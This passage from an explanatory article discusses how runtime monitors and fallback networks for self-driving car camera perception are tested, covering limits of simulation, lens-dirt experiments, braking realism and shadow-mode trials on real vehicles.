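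The tests can cover only some combinations of conditions because each simulation run takes about three minutes. Testing every combination of ten values for each of six conditions would take a million runs, or nearly six years on one computer. One set of tests placed a patch of dirt at different points on the simulated camera lens. The network that performed better overall failed when the dirt covered a few critical places, while the other network was less sensitive to the dirt. The average score would have hidden this problem, but a map of the failures showed when to switch networks.

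### The limits of simulation

Simulators let engineers repeat a scenario exactly and stage collisions without hurting anyone, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that real scenes differ from simulated ones and contain threats nobody thought to simulate. A monitor trained on simulated images may reject real ones, or miss a kind of glare the simulator doesn't produce. Dario and colleagues left real photographs out of their test because the network had been trained only on synthetic images.

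Simplified physics matters most when testing the switch. The car in the pedestrian experiment stopped completely between one frame and the next, so it had no braking distance and the test can't show whether an alarm came too late. A simulator used to test takeovers needs realistic delays, tyres and brakes, and engineers should compare its predictions with measurements from a track.

Tests with real vehicles can't cover every danger either. They also lack a perfect record of what was on the road, so engineers can't score a verdict at the time and have to store the sensor data and label it afterwards. Engineers can also run a new monitor on real vehicles without giving it control, and count how often it would have intervened. This gives a realistic false-alarm rate, but it can't show how the vehicle and the surrounding traffic would have reacted to the fallback.

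Road conditions change after the tests and cameras change as they age, so Ferreira and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation periodically on newly recorded data.
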